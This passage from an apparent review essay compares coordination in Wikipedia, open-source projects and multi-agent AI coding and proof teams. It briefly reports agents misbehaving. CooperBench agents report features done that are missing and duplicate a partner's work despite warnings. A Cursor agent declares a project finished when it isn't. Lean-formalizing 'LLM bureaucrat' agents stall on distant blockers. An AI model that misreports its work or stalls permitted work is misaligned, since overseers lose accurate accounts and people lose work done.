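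A second study used 4,601 suggestions that Wikipedia reviewers had made about 230 articles. It divided them into problems that one person could fix alone, such as a missing citation, and problems that required work across the article, such as poor organisation. Each doubling of editors raised the share of the second kind by 1.6 percentage points at average concentration. The increase disappeared when concentration, measured by the Gini coefficient, was about 0.13 above average. The division is questionable, however, because almost half of the second kind concerned conventions such as date formats, which one copy-editor can fix.

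In neither study did concentration improve articles by itself. It only changed what happened when more editors joined.

### Edits with and without discussion

*Effects of stigmergic and explicit coordination on Wikipedia article quality* (Crowston and Rezgui, 2020) directly compared discussed and undiscussed edits. The study followed 23 English articles for up to 14 years each, 296 article-years in total. A program scored each article's quality on a five-point scale at the start of every year. It applied one standard throughout, whereas human raters had become stricter over time.

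The study grouped each editor's changes into sessions, which ended when the editor stopped for 12 hours. All edits in a session counted as discussed if it included both the article and its Talk page, and as stigmergic (coordinated through the work itself) if it included only the article. The study tested whether the number of edits of each kind in one year predicted the article's quality at the start of the next. Because the model uses base-10 logarithms of the counts, multiplying a coefficient by about 0.3 gives the effect of doubling that kind of edit.

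| Kind of edit | Coefficient | Change in quality score if the number doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Major, article only | 0.462 | +0.14 |
| Minor, article only | 0.839 | +0.25 |
| Major, article and Talk page | 0.279 | +0.08 |
| Minor, article and Talk page | −0.197 | no clear effect |
| Major, Talk page only | 0.143 | no clear effect |

Crowston and Rezgui conclude that stigmergic edits, which contributors coordinate through the work itself, predict quality better than discussed edits. Discussion seemed worthwhile for at least some major changes but may have been a distraction for minor ones. Discussion without any editing did not predict improvement.

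Per edit, the gain from major discussed edits is roughly twice as large as the gain from major undiscussed ones, even though undiscussed edits have the larger coefficient in the table. The average article had 146 major undiscussed edits a year and 39 major discussed ones, so doubling the undiscussed edits takes nearly four times as many additional edits. The two coefficients are also too uncertain to rank, with plausible ranges of 0.11 to 0.81 for major undiscussed edits and 0.08 to 0.48 for major discussed ones. An editor who read a long Talk page discussion and followed its advice without posting anything still counts as stigmergic.

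A deeper problem, which also affects Kittur and Kraut's results, is that a common cause may influence both how editors coordinate and how good the article is. Editors often start talking because they disagree. An article on a disputed election attracts many editors, long arguments and frequent rewrites, and it may stay poor because the subject is difficult, however its editors coordinate. Discussion would then be correlated with low quality in large groups without causing it. Similarly, a high Gini coefficient may simply mean that an article has one devoted expert, who would have written it well in any case. Measuring edits in one year and quality in the next rules out the simplest reverse explanation, that good articles attract editors, but not a common cause. Ruling that out would require randomly assigning groups of editors to plan on the Talk page or to start writing.

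Counting messages can give the wrong idea of when discussion is useful. Kittur and Kraut found that discussion helped most early on. But in the six articles that *Life-cycle Changes in Modes of Coordination in Wikipedia Articles* followed, early growth happened almost without discussion, and the better articles had their discussion later. Both findings can be right, since early discussion may be valuable but rare.

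### How coordination grows with the group

As a project gains contributors, discussion and reverting grow faster than the group, while supervision and rule enforcement grow more slowly. *What makes Individual I's a Collective We* (Yoon, Kempes and colleagues, 2023) measured three kinds of coordination across Wikipedia projects whose numbers of contributors varied by a factor of about a thousand. Each kind grew roughly as a power of the number of contributors.

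| Kind of coordination | Exponent | With 10 times as many contributors | Amount per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual adjustment (discussions and reverts) | 1.3 | 20 times as much | doubles |
| Supervision by administrators | 0.9 | 8 times as much | falls by a fifth |
| Rule enforcement by bots | 0.7 | 5 times as much | halves |

With an exponent of 1.3, each contributor to a project a thousand times as large would take part in about eight times as much discussing and reverting. But 1.3 is far below 2, the exponent we would expect if every pair of contributors had to settle something between them, so most editors evidently don't need to deal with most others. Bots have the lowest exponent, presumably because a program that corrects one formatting error can correct ten thousand more without any new agreement.

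Yoon and colleagues combined discussions with reverts, so the figure cannot show whether larger groups talk more or undo each other's work more. It also doesn't show that the additional coordination was wasted, since a project with twice as many people might need all of those conversations.

### Agents that can talk

With agents, a researcher can turn off messaging and compare the results. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 652 pairs of programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Both tasks in a pair start from the same version of a library, and they ask for compatible features that affect overlapping code. The researchers wrote the features and tests, and checked that one solution could satisfy all of them.

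Two agents work at the same time in separate copies of the code, and each sees only the feature it is assigned to build. They can message each other at any time, and the recipient sees each message at its next step. Software then merges their code and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent is assigned both features. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which both features worked.

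| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Messages made no reliable difference for any model, although the agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. These models date from 2025, but in newer tests by Mediratta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did not reliably benefit from messages either.

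Messages did help when Git alone merged the code. They raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20%, because the agents had told each other which lines they would edit. But when the researchers resolved Git's conflicts by keeping both agents' lines, the pairs without messages rose to 27%, level with those that had talked. Merging software could therefore provide most of what the agents gained by talking.

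The agents still had to agree on a design, which the software could not do for them. One pair worked on a function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. The function groups items by a property such as their city. Agent A was to add a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value, and Agent B was to add one for descending order. In ten messages and more than 3,000 words, they settled who would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and in what order. A mentioned that capitals should make no difference by default. B later reported the opposite default in a status message, neither agent noticed the conflict, and the task failed.

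Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs to find out what had gone wrong:

- In 21, an agent had a wrong belief about its partner's work even though the partner had described it. In one such run, agent A announced that it would call a function that B was writing, and B explained where its code would go. A then wrote its own part as if B's code would not exist.
- In 16, an agent did not do what it had promised. One said it would add two settings to a function and later reported both as done, but the merged code contained only one, and the program crashed.
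- In the other 13, the agents never exchanged what they needed. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

As a result, agents often duplicated each other's work. In another run, A warned B not to add a section of code that A was already writing. B added the whole section anyway, including its own version of A's part. B's version was wrong, but it ended up in the merged code.

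In 37 of the 50 failures, the agents had communicated, but their later actions didn't match what they had told each other. *AECP* (2026), a proposed protocol for coding agents, is meant to address this by recording what each agent has committed to and checking its code against the record. A human programmer can do something similar by looking at a colleague's branch, but CooperBench agents could not see each other's copies and had to rely on what their partners told them. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes it harder for agents to trust a partner's word, since developers train models to be wary of claims they can't check.

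Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 52% when it did not. Messages in runs without conflicts also contained more line numbers and file names. Precise plans may prevent conflicts, or easier tasks may allow more precise plans, though the advantage of an early plan held at nearly every level of difficulty.

Even perfect information would probably recover only part of the loss from splitting work between agents. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of one program that had to use the same data structures. Hiding the code that set up those structures lowered a single agent's score by 11 percentage points. Splitting the job between two agents lowered the score by 16 points when both could see that code and by 20 when neither could. Most of the loss came from having two agents make choices that had to match.

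### Agents that share only a notebook

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which four agents could not message each other. They had short arithmetic tasks and a place to save notes, but none knew that the others existed or that all four were using the same notes. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and multiply the result by C_A, a number it did not have. Another had to work out C_A from the digits of 659838 and lacked the first agent's number, C_B.

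Each of the two agents checked the notes, found them empty and saved its own result, 34 for one and 39 for the other. Both checked again, found an entry with exactly the name they needed, and submitted the right answer, 1326. This is a nearly pure example of stigmergic coordination, in which agents coordinate through the traces they leave in a shared workspace.

With GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version of the experiment, which another researcher programmed independently, the figure was 47 of 50. When each agent had private notes instead, with identical instructions, the figure fell to zero in both versions. The agents saved their results just as often when nobody else could see them, so there is no sign that they were writing for a reader.

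The method's success depended on whether agents saved information to the notes and checked them again later. Some models hardly ever saved anything. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50 runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100, and they almost never succeeded. But when the researchers put the missing number into the notes beforehand, the same models found and used it nearly every time. Without the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Every agent still looked once at the start, when the notes were empty, but none checked again after its partner had written something.

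On Wikipedia, watchlist alerts do this second job. An agent working from a copy of a codebase gets none unless somebody builds them.

The arithmetic task was unusually suited to this kind of coordination. It supplied the names C_A and C_B, so both agents used the same labels without having to agree on them, and each number had only one correct value. In the same run, the other two agents both saved a result under the less distinctive name "eighth_term", and the second result overwrote the first. The agent that lost its entry noticed that the saved number was wrong for its own task and ignored it. In a codebase, an agent may have no independent way to tell that a saved result is wrong for its task.

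### Does talk stop paying in larger teams of agents?

Kittur and Kraut found that discussion helps small groups but stops helping as they grow. Testing this on agents would require varying messaging and team size together on a shared artifact. CooperBench varied them separately. When it varied team size, agents could always message each other, and success on 46 tasks fell from 68.6% for two agents to 46.5% for three and 30.0% for four.

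Some of that decline would be expected even if talk worked equally well at every team size, because larger teams have more ways to fail. If agents succeeded independently, the 68.6% rate for two agents would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. If instead each pair of agents had to fit their work together, with a 68.6% chance of success per pair, the rates would be 32% and 10%. The actual results lie between these two sets of figures, so the agents did interfere with each other, but less than the pair calculation predicts. It is unclear whether talk reduced or increased this interference, because the larger teams were not tested without messages.

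*COOP²* (2026) comes closer, in a simulated world where agents compete for resources and tools. Three agents running GPT-5.4 scored 809 without communicating and 267 when they communicated through a central agent. Messages interrupted their work, and their separate plans were already good. Six agents scored 691 without communicating. In most set-ups with a central agent or a chain of agents, six agents exchanged nearly twice as many messages as three, so messages per agent hardly changed. For this model, communication was harmful even in the smallest team, which differs from the human pattern. The agents also worked under a time limit, while Wikipedia editors can take a week to answer a question.

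Larger teams don't always do worse. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), self-organising teams of 64 and 256 agents produced work of practically the same quality, scoring 0.964 and 0.967 on a scale up to 1. But about 45% of the 256 agents chose to do nothing, so the number of working agents grew much less than the size of the team.

The clearest evidence that talk reduces the value of a larger team comes from *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after an old finding that people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. The paper estimates how many independent agents a team of N is really worth:

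effective size = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^−β)

Here c measures how similar the agents' answers are, and β measures how quickly that similarity fades as the team grows. If β is zero, the team's effective size can never exceed 1/c, however many agents join. On open-ended maths problems, β was close to zero when agents read and debated each other's answers, and about 0.25 when each agent reviewed only its own. If c were 0.25 in both cases, a value chosen for illustration, a team of 30 would be equivalent to 3.6 independent agents with debate and 7.3 with self-review.

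This resembles the human result but has a different cause. The debating agents became less useful as a group because they adopted one another's answers, and a crowd of independent guesses is useful only while the guesses differ. On a shared codebase, it helps when two agents settle on the same function name, so conformity would do less harm there and would sometimes be the whole purpose of talking.

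## Who should divide the work and decide what goes in?

Dividing the work and deciding what goes into the artifact are separate jobs. A manager in a firm does both. Most open-source projects let contributors pick their own tasks, but only a small core group or a hierarchy of maintainers decides what goes in. In a team of agents, an orchestrator divides the work and sometimes also decides what goes in.

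### A small core

*Two Case Studies of Open Source Software Development* (Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb, 2002) reconstructs the early years of the Apache web server from its version history, emails and problem reports. Nearly 400 people contributed code, but the 15 most active developers wrote 88% of the new lines. The top 15 made a smaller share of the fixes, 66%. About 3,000 people reported problems, and the 15 most frequent reporters sent only 5% of the reports.

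Apache's core developers had no manager. They worked on whatever they knew or cared about and discussed it by email. If they disagreed about a change, they voted, and the change needed at least three votes in favour and no vetoes. The researchers, one of whom had co-founded Apache, suspected that such informal methods work for no more than 10 to 15 people.

Mozilla, the web browser project that Netscape opened to volunteers in 1998, was bigger. About 20 to 40 people wrote four fifths of the code in a typical part of the project, and they worked under stricter rules. Each part had an owner who had to approve changes to it, and a second, senior reviewer checked how each change would affect the rest of the program. Two projects are too few to establish a limit of 15, and Mozilla also differed in that Netscape paid many of its core developers.

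### Maintainers in Linux

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, receives too many changes for one group to review. A programmer who wants to fix the code for a network card looks up its maintainer in a file named MAINTAINERS, then emails the change to that person and to a public mailing list. If the maintainer accepts the change, they add it to their own copy of the kernel. It then goes to the maintainer for all networking code, who collects changes from many such maintainers. Every nine or ten weeks, Linus Torvalds opens a two-week "merge window" and takes in whole collections of changes from the senior maintainers.

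Torvalds therefore relies almost entirely on other people's judgement. According to the kernel's development guide, he personally chose 112 of the more than 9,500 changes in one 2011 release. Because changes from different areas can conflict, a test version called linux-next combines the maintainers' copies before the merge window opens.

Maintainers form a formal hierarchy, but they control only what goes in. They can refuse a volunteer's change but can't order the volunteer to write a different one.

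### Layers that one person can finish

*Collaboration Through Open Superposition* (Howison and Crowston, 2014) proposes an explanation of how large features get built when nobody assigns the work. The idea came from taking part in the development of BibDesk, a reference manager, and was then tested on the records of two chat programs, Fire and Gaim. Programmers worked alone on the overwhelming majority of tasks. When a task was too big for one person, they usually postponed it instead of forming a team.

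Suppose users want an address book that synchronises with their phones. This requires a new storage format, a network connection and account settings, which is more work than any volunteer wants to take on. A year later, one volunteer has changed the storage format to make searching faster, and another has added a network connection for backups. The remaining work now takes a weekend, and a third volunteer does it. Each change was useful by itself, so none of the three had to rely on a promise from the others.

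The method needs little management but requires patience. Volunteers can leave a feature undone for a year, but a company with a delivery date usually has to divide the job and assign the parts.

### What authority costs volunteers

In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tried to measure the downside of giving a few people authority over the artifact. They tested the "iron law of oligarchy", Robert Michels's early twentieth-century argument that as a membership organisation grows, a small group of early leaders takes control and begins to serve its own interests.

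The sample consisted of 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a company that hosts volunteer-written wikis, with every edit from 2004 to April 2010. Shaw and Hill looked at administrators, the members with formal powers, and used three measures:

- **New administrators.** When a wiki had about 2.7 times as many contributors (one unit on a logarithmic scale), the odds of it appointing a new administrator were 19% lower.
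- **Administrative work.** With the total amount of such work held constant, a 1% increase in accounts went with a 3% increase in the part that administrators did themselves.
- **Reverts of experienced members.** With the amount of editing by experienced members held constant, a 1% increase in accounts went with a 5% increase in the number of their edits that administrators reverted.

All three results fit Michels's law, but the third also has a more innocent explanation. As a wiki fills up, a larger share of new edits may be unnecessary, even when experienced members make them. The study did not test whether the articles got worse. Most of these wikis were small, with fewer than 800 accounts in 95% of the weekly observations, and some stayed fairly democratic.

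Written rules may make a project's hierarchy look milder than it is in daily practice. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) examined projects of the Apache Software Foundation. More of the rules applied to ordinary participants than to administrators, but those rules were no stricter.

### Teams of equal agents

Most evidence on large agent teams comes from the developers who built them. Their reports describe a few runs, mostly without a control group, and they often changed several things at once when something broke. The reports are therefore better evidence of what goes wrong than of which fix worked.

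*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes Cursor's first approach, in which agents of equal status used one shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, but they sometimes held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Lin then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected a change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This ended the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks, and none took on the hard parts of the project.

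A flat group did better at Anthropic a month later. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. An agent claimed a task by saving a small file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another. Each agent merged the others' changes with its own and published the result. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

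Cursor's agents all needed to lock the same file, while each of Carlini's locks covered one task. Carlini's agents also had hundreds of failing tests to choose from, so they could easily find separate work.

That advantage disappeared when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one huge test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and only the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files in that smaller group. Different agents could now find different bugs without anyone assigning them.

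Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests. After two weeks and almost $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor. It still used GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it generated was slow. Willison (2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the compiler and was generally impressed.

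### Planners and workers

Cursor gave up on equal agents and separated planning from coding. Lin describes several failed versions in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In one, a planner wrote a complete plan in advance and a lead agent carried it out with workers, but all the agents had to wait for the slowest worker. In the next, a single agent planned, supervised, reviewed and merged. It had too many jobs, and it sometimes stopped launching workers, did the coding itself or declared the project finished when it wasn't.

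In the version that worked, a root planner was responsible for the whole goal. It could give part of the goal to a subplanner, which could divide that part further. Each worker did one task in its own copy of the code and reported to the planner that had requested the task. Several hundred agents at a time spent about a week building a web browser, wrote more than a million lines of code and saved up to 1,000 changes an hour.

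At first, an integrator agent checked and merged all the workers' changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it and let them merge their own changes. He also dropped the requirement that every change leave the code free of errors, because one small mistake would stop the whole team, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. He accepted a low, steady rate of errors and suggested a final clean-up before release.

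The browser worked as a demonstration but "fell far short of polished software", Lin wrote in July in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. For that report, he had the old system and a redesigned one each build a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Both systems used the same models and had the same time limit.

With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in just under two hours before Lin stopped it. The new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the same file, causing 7,771 conflicts in it. Planners also unknowingly duplicated each other's work, and the program ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language.

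In the new system, planners had to make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two parts they handed out involved the same decision. Agents could report a file that had grown too large, and another agent would split it up. When two changes conflicted, a neutral agent combined them, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves. Unlike the old integrator, the neutral agent dealt only with conflicts, so most changes didn't have to wait for it.

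After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. This is closer to a controlled comparison than the other developers' reports. But Lin changed many things at once, including the version control system, and describes only one run for each combination of models, so the results don't show how much any single change helped.

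### Larger teams in mathematics

Some of the largest agent teams translate mathematics into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 agent runs, spread over one week, to translate a 500-page textbook. A program handed out the work. Some agents received a chapter and wrote down its definitions and theorems, others received a theorem to prove, and others took problems from a shared list. Two reviewer agents, one for the mathematics and one for the quality of the code, had to approve each change before it entered a single merge queue.

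The agents completed all 340 main theorems and definitions, at an estimated cost of $100,000, but only about 12% of the runs ended with a merged change. One reason was that the main version changed while an agent's work waited in the queue, so the agent had to revise it. After several conflicts, agents gave up and added a new problem to the list, which launched more agents and made the queue longer.

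Strict rules also turned some agents into what the researchers call "LLM bureaucrats". These agents had to document exactly what was blocking them, and they explained why their work had to wait for a distant problem. With looser rules, agents showed more initiative but duplicated code and followed different conventions. The researchers paused the run a few times and had separate agents investigate each unfinished theorem, clear out old entries and suggest what to do next. More changes then got through. The researchers recommend allowing more freedom early in a project and tightening the rules towards the end.

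Anthropic used dozens of agents to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it published in September 2026. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents wrote it in 11 days. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform that stores each theorem as a separate entry and records which theorems it depends on. If theorem C follows from A and B, one agent can prove A while another proves B, and a third can prove that A and B imply C.

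Agents used this map to choose what to prove next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, and these checks caught several false statements. Humans wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities.

These resemble Howison and Crowston's layers, because one agent can finish each piece and the next can build on it, but the agents waited hours or days for the lower layers instead of a year. The method depends on Lean, which rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, and most software has no check that complete. Lean doesn't check whether a proof is efficient, though. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard found this proof took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, the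 main library of Lean mathematics.

A market is another option. *Agent Hunt* (2026) describes a system that puts bounties on theorems and lets agents compete and collaborate to prove them.

### Controlled comparisons

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared team structures using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. It tested nine models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, structure and task. In the independent structure, agents worked alone and a program combined their answers. In the centralised structure, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In the decentralised structure, agents discussed the work as equals. The hybrid structure had an orchestrator but also allowed some discussion between agents.

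The table gives the average score of a single agent and the percentage by which each kind of team did better or worse.

| Task | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 0.318 | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 0.629 | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 0.568 | −70% | −50% | −42% |

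The type of task mattered far more than whether the team had an orchestrator. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. To make a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and crafted the wall. An orchestrator split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

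An orchestrator beat discussion among equals only in financial analysis. At fixing software, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 2% and 15%. On computer administration, centralised teams did 19% worse than a single agent and independent agents did 2% better. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each of these last two sets, so small differences there mean little.

They also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These figures are estimates of how much additional work coordination failures caused, so they are weaker evidence for an orchestrator than they seem. The teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

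Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks, so better models may reduce the need to divide work. *Numina Fuse* (2026), a report on another system for writing Lean proofs, notes that in early 2026 delegation had partly made up for agents that did not reliably finish long tasks.

An orchestrator has a clear advantage when requests compete for the same code. In tests by Mediratta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied 58% of contradictory pairs of requests when an orchestrator saw both requests and delegated them. That is far more than when two agents worked unaware of each other, but only slightly more than with a single hand-off.

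### Thousands of principals

In all these tests, somebody could give the orchestrator the whole goal, but with thousands of independent principals, nobody knows the whole goal. Mediratta and colleagues object mainly that one orchestrator could not process so many requests, but gathering the necessary knowledge is also a problem. *Building Governance Capability in Online Social Production* (Aaltonen and Lanzara, 2015) draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and that no central authority can collect it all. In an open project, those in charge may not even know who the contributors are. English Wikipedia grew from six contributors in January 2001 to 191,138 in March 2007, and no planner could have listed in advance what they all wanted to write.

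One answer is to divide authority by area, as Linux does, which makes the number of requests more manageable. Suppose 5,000 agents each propose two changes a day and each change takes five minutes to test. A single queue can test only 288 of the 10,000 changes a day. If the changes are split evenly among 50 areas with their own queues, each queue receives 200 a day and can keep up.

A maintainer also eases the knowledge problem, because they don't need to find out what everyone wants. Principals bring their own proposals, and the maintainer only has to judge them. But a maintainer doesn't divide the work as an orchestrator would, so conflicts show up only after agents have written the code, unless the agents announce their plans first.

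Whether the split works depends on whether conflicting changes go to the same maintainer. The two requests about sorting names change the same line, so they go to one maintainer, who can ask for a line that satisfies both. In the price cache example, the cache and the bulk update might belong to different areas. Two maintainers could then each approve a change that is correct by itself, and the program would still return old prices. Linux has linux-next for such cases, and Mozilla had its second reviewer. If every change that affects two areas has to pass through one common queue, only 288 a day can get through in the example, or just under 3% of the total. Testing changes in batches, as Gloeckle and colleagues suggest, would raise the limit, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when two principals want incompatible things.

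Cursor's subplanners are the largest test of divided authority among agents. In the old system, planners with information about each other still reversed each other's changes to the same files because they were working from different designs. Lin had them record decisions in shared documents and added an agent to reconcile contradictions. All the planners served one principal, so they shared a goal and differed only on how to reach it.

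In a few projects, the agents work for several people. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes three engineers whose agents worked in one repository. The engineers claimed separate milestones, a bot compiled each change and merged the accepted ones, and experts reviewed the mathematical statements. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), each researcher ran a separate team of agents, and their shared repository had one directory for each problem. Some of its rules for accepting work were purely numerical. For example, a new solution could replace an existing one if it was at least 20% shorter and reduced the cost.

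Dividing the work by area succeeded in both projects, but they had few principals, who all wanted the same thing, and Lean could check the proofs. Neither project shows what would happen with thousands of principals who want different things from the same code. The owner of each area would have to choose between their requests, and would gain the kind of power that Shaw and Hill found administrators holding on to. Even if an agent reviews the changes, the person or company that writes its instructions decides whose changes get in.

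## What keeps the whole consistent when nobody writes all of it?

On 1 February 2007, Penguin Books and De Montfort University opened a wiki called *A Million Penguins* and invited the public to write a novel on it together. The wiki used the same software as Wikipedia, and anyone who registered could add to, change or delete any part of the text. It received 9,000 edits in the first three weeks, according to the university's web page of the same name.

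The plot changed faster than anyone could read it. Characters appeared and vanished, and a contributor called YellowBanana pasted the word "banana" over and over. Spencer (2011) describes in a doctoral thesis how the editors stopped trying to follow the text live after the first weekend and instead paused all writing for a few hours each day. During these "reading windows" they could read an unchanging version, fix links and delete pornography. The pauses helped them catch up, but no single plot emerged.

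Bruce Mason and Sue Thomas examined the result in the project's research report, which Spencer summarises. Most of the 1,476 registered users edited once or never, and a few people made most of the roughly 11,000 edits. They left several versions of one novel, fragments of others and dozens of unconnected characters. Large groups editing Wikipedia articles tended to get better results when a small core did most of the work, but here the most active people weren't writing the same book.

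David Weinberger, a writer on internet culture, had expected trouble. He wrote in *A million penguins at a keyboard…*, a blog post about the launch, that a novel has "too many dependencies" for a wiki. If somebody renames Carlo to Conchita in chapter 1, someone has to update the other chapters. If a penguin invents pockets in chapter 2, Freida has somewhere to put her souvenir glass in chapter 9. Weinberger noted that Wikipedia's editors can settle a dispute by looking at the world, whereas a novel's writers have only their own taste. He also admitted that four years earlier he would have guessed wrong about Wikipedia.

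### Measuring consistency

A page or module is locally consistent if it agrees with itself, and the artifact is globally consistent if its pages or modules agree with each other. A chapter of the wiki novel could portray Carlo consistently throughout, and so be locally consistent, while he was dead in the next chapter.

The simplest way to measure factual consistency is to pick a fact that appears in several places and count the contradictions. A contradiction is local if a village's article gives its population as 235 in the opening and 310 further down, and global if the article gives 235 throughout but a list of villages in the district gives 310.

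In software, a module's own tests measure local consistency, and tests on the assembled program measure global consistency. The STALE benchmark counts only failures of global consistency.

Choices of wording have no right answer to test against, so researchers measure consistency by how often two uses match. Suppose two pages each mention the fourth round of a test ten times. One page has "R4" nine times and "#4" once, and the other has "R4" once and "#4" nine times. Within each page, 36 of the 45 pairs of mentions match, or 80%, so local consistency is high. Global consistency is low, because only 18 of the 100 pairs that take one mention from each page match. If everyone had written "R4", both figures would be 100%.

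None of these measures detects a mistake that all the parts share.

### Rules that anyone can look up

Wikipedia's volunteers keep a Manual of Style, a large set of pages on matters such as italics, units and headings. Few newcomers read it before they edit. Other editors correct the text afterwards and link to the relevant rule if somebody objects, so they don't have to repeat the same argument on every article.

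Wikipedia's Manual of Style requires date formats and spelling to be consistent only within each article. Editors may write "5 December" or "December 5", as long as each article sticks to one format. An article with strong ties to a country uses that country's spelling. Other articles keep the spelling they already have, and if editors can't agree, they go back to the variety that an early version of the article established. The difference matters little to readers when one article uses "colour" and the next uses "color", and a single standard would probably have caused repeated quarrels between British and American volunteers.

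Article names need stricter rules because a link works only if it contains the exact title. Editors generally choose the name that readers are most likely to recognise, so the article is "Bill Clinton" and not "William Jefferson Clinton". They also create redirects, pages that send readers from other names to the right article. Without redirects, two people could easily write separate articles about the same president and not notice.

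Templates go further, because they leave less for each contributor to decide. A template is a piece of text or layout that editors store once and the software inserts into every page that uses it. The box that lists a town's population, area and mayor at the side of its article comes from a template used in hundreds of thousands of articles. Changing the template's layout changes the box in all of them. A mistake in the template also appears in all of them, so Wikipedia lets only trusted editors change the most widely used templates.

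Written rules should suit agents well. An agent can load a file of conventions every time it starts, and many software projects now provide one, whereas a volunteer who wants to fix a comma won't read a manual first. Agents also seem to need rules. Without strict rules, Gloeckle and colleagues' agents drifted into different conventions.

### One place for each fact

Storing a fact such as a population figure once, and having every page draw on it, helps keep the figure the same in forty places. A style rule covers how people write the figure but does not keep its value consistent across pages.

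Wikipedia had to keep the links between its language editions consistent. Until 2013, every article carried its own list of links to articles on the same subject in other languages. If 50 editions had an article about Lviv, each listed the other 49, for a total of 2,450 links. When one edition renamed its article, 49 lists went out of date. A new article in a 51st language needed 50 links of its own and one more in each of the 50 existing articles. Bots did most of the updating, but they could copy a wrong link from one edition to the next.

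Each Wikipedia article used to carry its own list of links to the same article in other languages. Wikidata, a shared database that opened in October 2012, replaced these lists with a single entry for each subject. The entry for Lviv contains the article's title in each language, so 50 editions need 50 links instead of 2,450, and renaming an article means changing one line. A bot called Addbot removed many of the old links from the articles.

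Contributors to a single store must agree on what counts as one thing. Some editions have one article about the bank robbers Bonnie and Clyde, and others have an article on each, so an article about Clyde may have no exact counterpart in another edition to link to. Wikidata's volunteers handle this with three entries, one for each robber and one for the pair, but a reader of the article on Clyde may still not find an article on the pair.

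Wikidata also stores facts, such as a city's population with its date and source, and any edition of Wikipedia can display them. Editors of the English edition have been wary of this because somebody can change a figure on Wikidata without leaving an entry in the article's version history, and one false value can reach dozens of editions at once.

A store would have solved only half of Weinberger's problem. If the novelists had kept the character's name in a template, changing it from Carlo to Conchita would have updated every chapter. A template would not have helped with the pockets, because the person who added them in chapter 2 had no reason to know that a scene in chapter 9 depended on there being no pockets.

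Programmers limit such hidden dependencies by fixing the interfaces between modules. A module's interface is the set of functions it offers to the rest of the program, along with what each function takes and returns. If the interface specifies that a lookup function returns a dictionary, the function's author can rewrite everything inside the function, and nobody else has to read the new code.

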